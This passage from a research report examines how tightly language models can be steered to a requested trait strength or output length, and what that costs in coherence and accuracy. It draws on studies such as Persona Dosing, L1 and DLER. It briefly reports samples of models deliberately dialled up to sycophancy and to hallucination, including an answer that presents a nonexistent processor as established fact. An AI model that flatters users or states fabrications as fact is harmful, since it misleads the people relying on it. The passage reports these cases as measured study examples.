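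Persona Dosing calibrates only the average score over many answers. When Jin and colleagues asked a further-trained Llama controller for a sycophancy of 40, 100 answers averaged 38.1, but one that began "I couldn't agree more with your insightful observation" scored 83.4. In a Qwen example, requests of 20, 40, 60 and 80 on the same question gave single answers that scored 0, 26.6, 78.4 and 84. A single answer can therefore be far from the request, but the team chose these examples for readability, so they don't show how often this happens.

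### Coherence at each requested degree

Persona Dosing's detailed results also show how coherence changes with the requested degree.

| Trait and model | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apathy, Llama-3.1-8B | 89.6 | 84.8 | 73.5 | unreachable |
| Humour, Llama-3.1-8B | 86.2 | 85.2 | 79.9 | 68.4 |
| Impoliteness, Llama-3.1-8B | 87.3 | 84.4 | 79.8 | 70.5 |
| Sycophancy, Llama-3.1-8B | 89.5 | 89.8 | 89.4 | 86.8 |
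| Sycophancy, Qwen3-8B | 88.9 | 90.0 | 92.1 | 92.9 |

Stronger apathy, humour and impoliteness made Llama's answers less coherent, mostly at the top of the scale. Stronger sycophancy had little effect on coherence in Llama and was associated with slightly higher coherence in Qwen. So how much coherence drops at high strength depends on the trait.

These tests did not measure the effect of greater precision, because none of them asked for a narrower tolerance. The errors show only how well a calibration curve carried over to new questions. Llama met 11 of its 22 reachable requests to within 5 points, and coherence averaged 79.3 on those, compared with 86.2 on the other 11. But eight of the 11 accurate cases were requests for 60 or 80, compared with only two of the others, so the difference probably comes mostly from the strength requested. In Qwen, the accurate cases were more coherent than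 the others, at 88.5 against 85.9.

A coherent answer can still be false. With hallucination set to 80, Qwen was asked how the Quantium X7 processor, which doesn't exist, differs from earlier quantum computers. It described the processor's advantages as established fact, and the answer scored 84.1 for coherence.

### Exact lengths and maximum lengths

Length is a better test case because a program can count tokens exactly and check the answers to maths problems. In *Mid-Think* (2026), accuracy fell as answers got shorter. Qwen3-14B solved 94.4% of the problems in MATH500 with about 4,900 tokens per answer, 92.8% with about 2,850 and 86.3% with about 900. This drop reflects shorter reasoning rather than more precise control, because the method did not vary how exactly the model hit a target length.

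Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, come closest to separating the two costs. They started from DeepScaleR, the 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model mentioned earlier, and added a request such as "Think for 1,024 tokens" to each training problem. L1-Exact learns by reinforcement learning from the reward

$$\mathbb{I}(\text{correct}) - \alpha\,|n^* - n|,$$

where $n^*$ is the requested length, $n$ the actual length and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With $\alpha = 0.0003$, a correct answer that misses the target by 1,000 tokens earns 0.7 instead of 1. A higher $\alpha$ would enforce the length more strictly.

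A second model, L1-Max, treats the number as an upper limit. Its reward is

$$\mathbb{I}(\text{correct}) \cdot \mathrm{clip}\big(\alpha(n^* - n) + 0.5,\; 0,\; 1\big),$$

where "clip" keeps the value between 0 and 1. A correct answer earns 0.5 at the limit, 0.8 if it is 1,000 tokens shorter and 0.2 if it is 1,000 tokens longer. The model can therefore use few tokens on easy problems and more on hard ones.

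The table compares the two models when their answers had similar average lengths. Accuracy is the average over four maths tests.

| L1-Exact, tokens | L1-Exact, accuracy | L1-Max, tokens | L1-Max, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 758 | 41.2% | 720 | 46.2% |
| 820 | 41.9% | 866 | 48.5% |
| 859 | 42.2% | 816 | 47.8% |

L1-Max was 5 to 7 points more accurate than L1-Exact at about the same average length. The three rows share some measurements, so they aren't independent tests. The gap was smaller at larger budgets. L1-Exact scored about 1% below a version of the model trained without length requests, while L1-Max matched that version.

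Precision seems to have lowered accuracy here, probably in part because L1-Max was free to vary the length between easy and hard problems. But L1-Max started from the finished L1-Exact model and trained for 120 more steps with a different reward, so some of the gain may come from the extra training. An upper limit is also a different kind of request from a wide tolerance around a target. Requiring an exact length may have lowered accuracy by up to 5 to 7 points at short lengths, and possibly by much less.

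L1-Exact is also more precise on average than on single answers. On maths problems, its average length was within about 3% of the request, while the typical miss for a single answer (the root-mean-square error) was 18.4%. Aggarwal and Welleck trained it for another 500 steps with the exact-length objective, which cut the typical miss to 10.0% and left the error of the average almost unchanged. Accuracy fell slightly for long requested lengths. They suggest this is because the stricter model has less freedom to write more when a problem is hard.

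This comparison isolates precision fairly well, since the requested lengths stayed the same and the answers came closer to them. The extra training could still have changed accuracy for other reasons. Varying $\alpha$ would have been a better test, but it was kept fixed.

### What later work on length adds

Later work has mostly used upper limits or broad levels. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training a model for about 300 steps on L1's exact-length reward to teach it to control length, then for about 100 steps on the maximum-length reward to teach it to save tokens where it can. *ORBIT* (2026) trains a few clearly separated levels of reasoning effort, and the prompt determines which one is used.

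An upper limit on length can be strict without an obvious further loss of accuracy. *DLER* (2025) compares several penalties for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, all with a target of 4,000 tokens. Some reduce the reward gradually, as L1-Max does, and the harshest removes it entirely once an answer exceeds the target. The penalties produced different combinations of length and accuracy, but all fell on about the same trade-off curve, and the harshest did as well as the more complicated ones or better. Accuracy therefore seems to depend on how short the answers become, not on how abruptly the reward falls.

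Training for a tight limit can also lower a model's accuracy when the limit no longer applies. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on maths problems with a cap of about 4,000 tokens. Before training, all its answers to the AIME problems ran into that cap, so filtering would have returned almost nothing. Training raised accuracy under the cap by 34.8 points. But with 64,000 tokens available, the trained model scored 30.2 points below the original and used only about 5,000 tokens on average, compared with the original's 27,300. Making it continue after it had finished didn't improve its AIME score.

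Much of the original model's low score under the cap came from unfinished answers. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, stopping its reasoning at 4,000 tokens and asking for an answer raised accuracy by 56.2 points without any training. Cutting the text off without asking for an answer can therefore make a strict limit look far more harmful than it is.

These costs come from a low limit rather than from exactness. *Learning Adaptive Reasoning Paths for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) varies a "length tolerance" from 200 to 500 and finds lower accuracy on complex tasks at small values. The same applies to this result, because a smaller tolerance penalises more of the longer answers and so makes answers shorter as well as control stricter.

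### Experiments that hold the target fixed

Only three experiments in this report tighten control around a fixed target and also measure answer quality. One is the extra training of L1-Exact. Another is Guo and colleagues' test, in which putting too much weight on matching the requested level lowered answer quality, although the traits they controlled were themselves forms of quality.

Retkowski and Waibel (2025), in *Zero-Shot Strategies for Length-Controllable Summarization*, ran the test closest to the ideal filter. They had Llama-3-8B write several summaries of a video transcript and kept the one closest to the requested length. With a target of 50 words, this raised the share of summaries within the allowed tolerance from 79.7% to 98.5% and cut the average miss from 3.5 words to 1.4. Averaged over all the length targets, GPT-4o preferred the filtered summaries to ordinary ones in 50.3%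 of comparisons. On news articles, the overlap with reference summaries hardly changed.

The theory predicts this when acceptable answers are common. Filtering barely helped when they were rare. With a target of 50 tokens, ordinary summaries averaged 136 tokens, and choosing the one closest to the target raised compliance only from 0.8% to 2.1%. The quality result also depends on a judge's preferences, so it doesn't rule out a small loss of factual accuracy.

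*Expert Preference-based Evaluation of Automated Related Work Generation* (2025) varies the tolerance most directly, changing how far a text may differ, in percent, from a fixed target length. It reports only how often o3-mini's texts pass. With a narrow tolerance, successive drafts alternated between too long and too short, and few passed.

None of these experiments holds a style such as warmth at a fixed degree and measures accuracy as the tolerance narrows. Results on length may not apply to warmth, because a reasoning model needs tokens to work out a solution but doesn't obviously need a particular level of warmth. One could test this without any training by sampling many answers to each factual question at one control setting, keeping those within 15, 5 and 2 points of the requested warmth, and comparing the accuracy of the three groups. The groups would need the same average warmth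 on every question, since otherwise a difference in accuracy could come from strength rather than precision.
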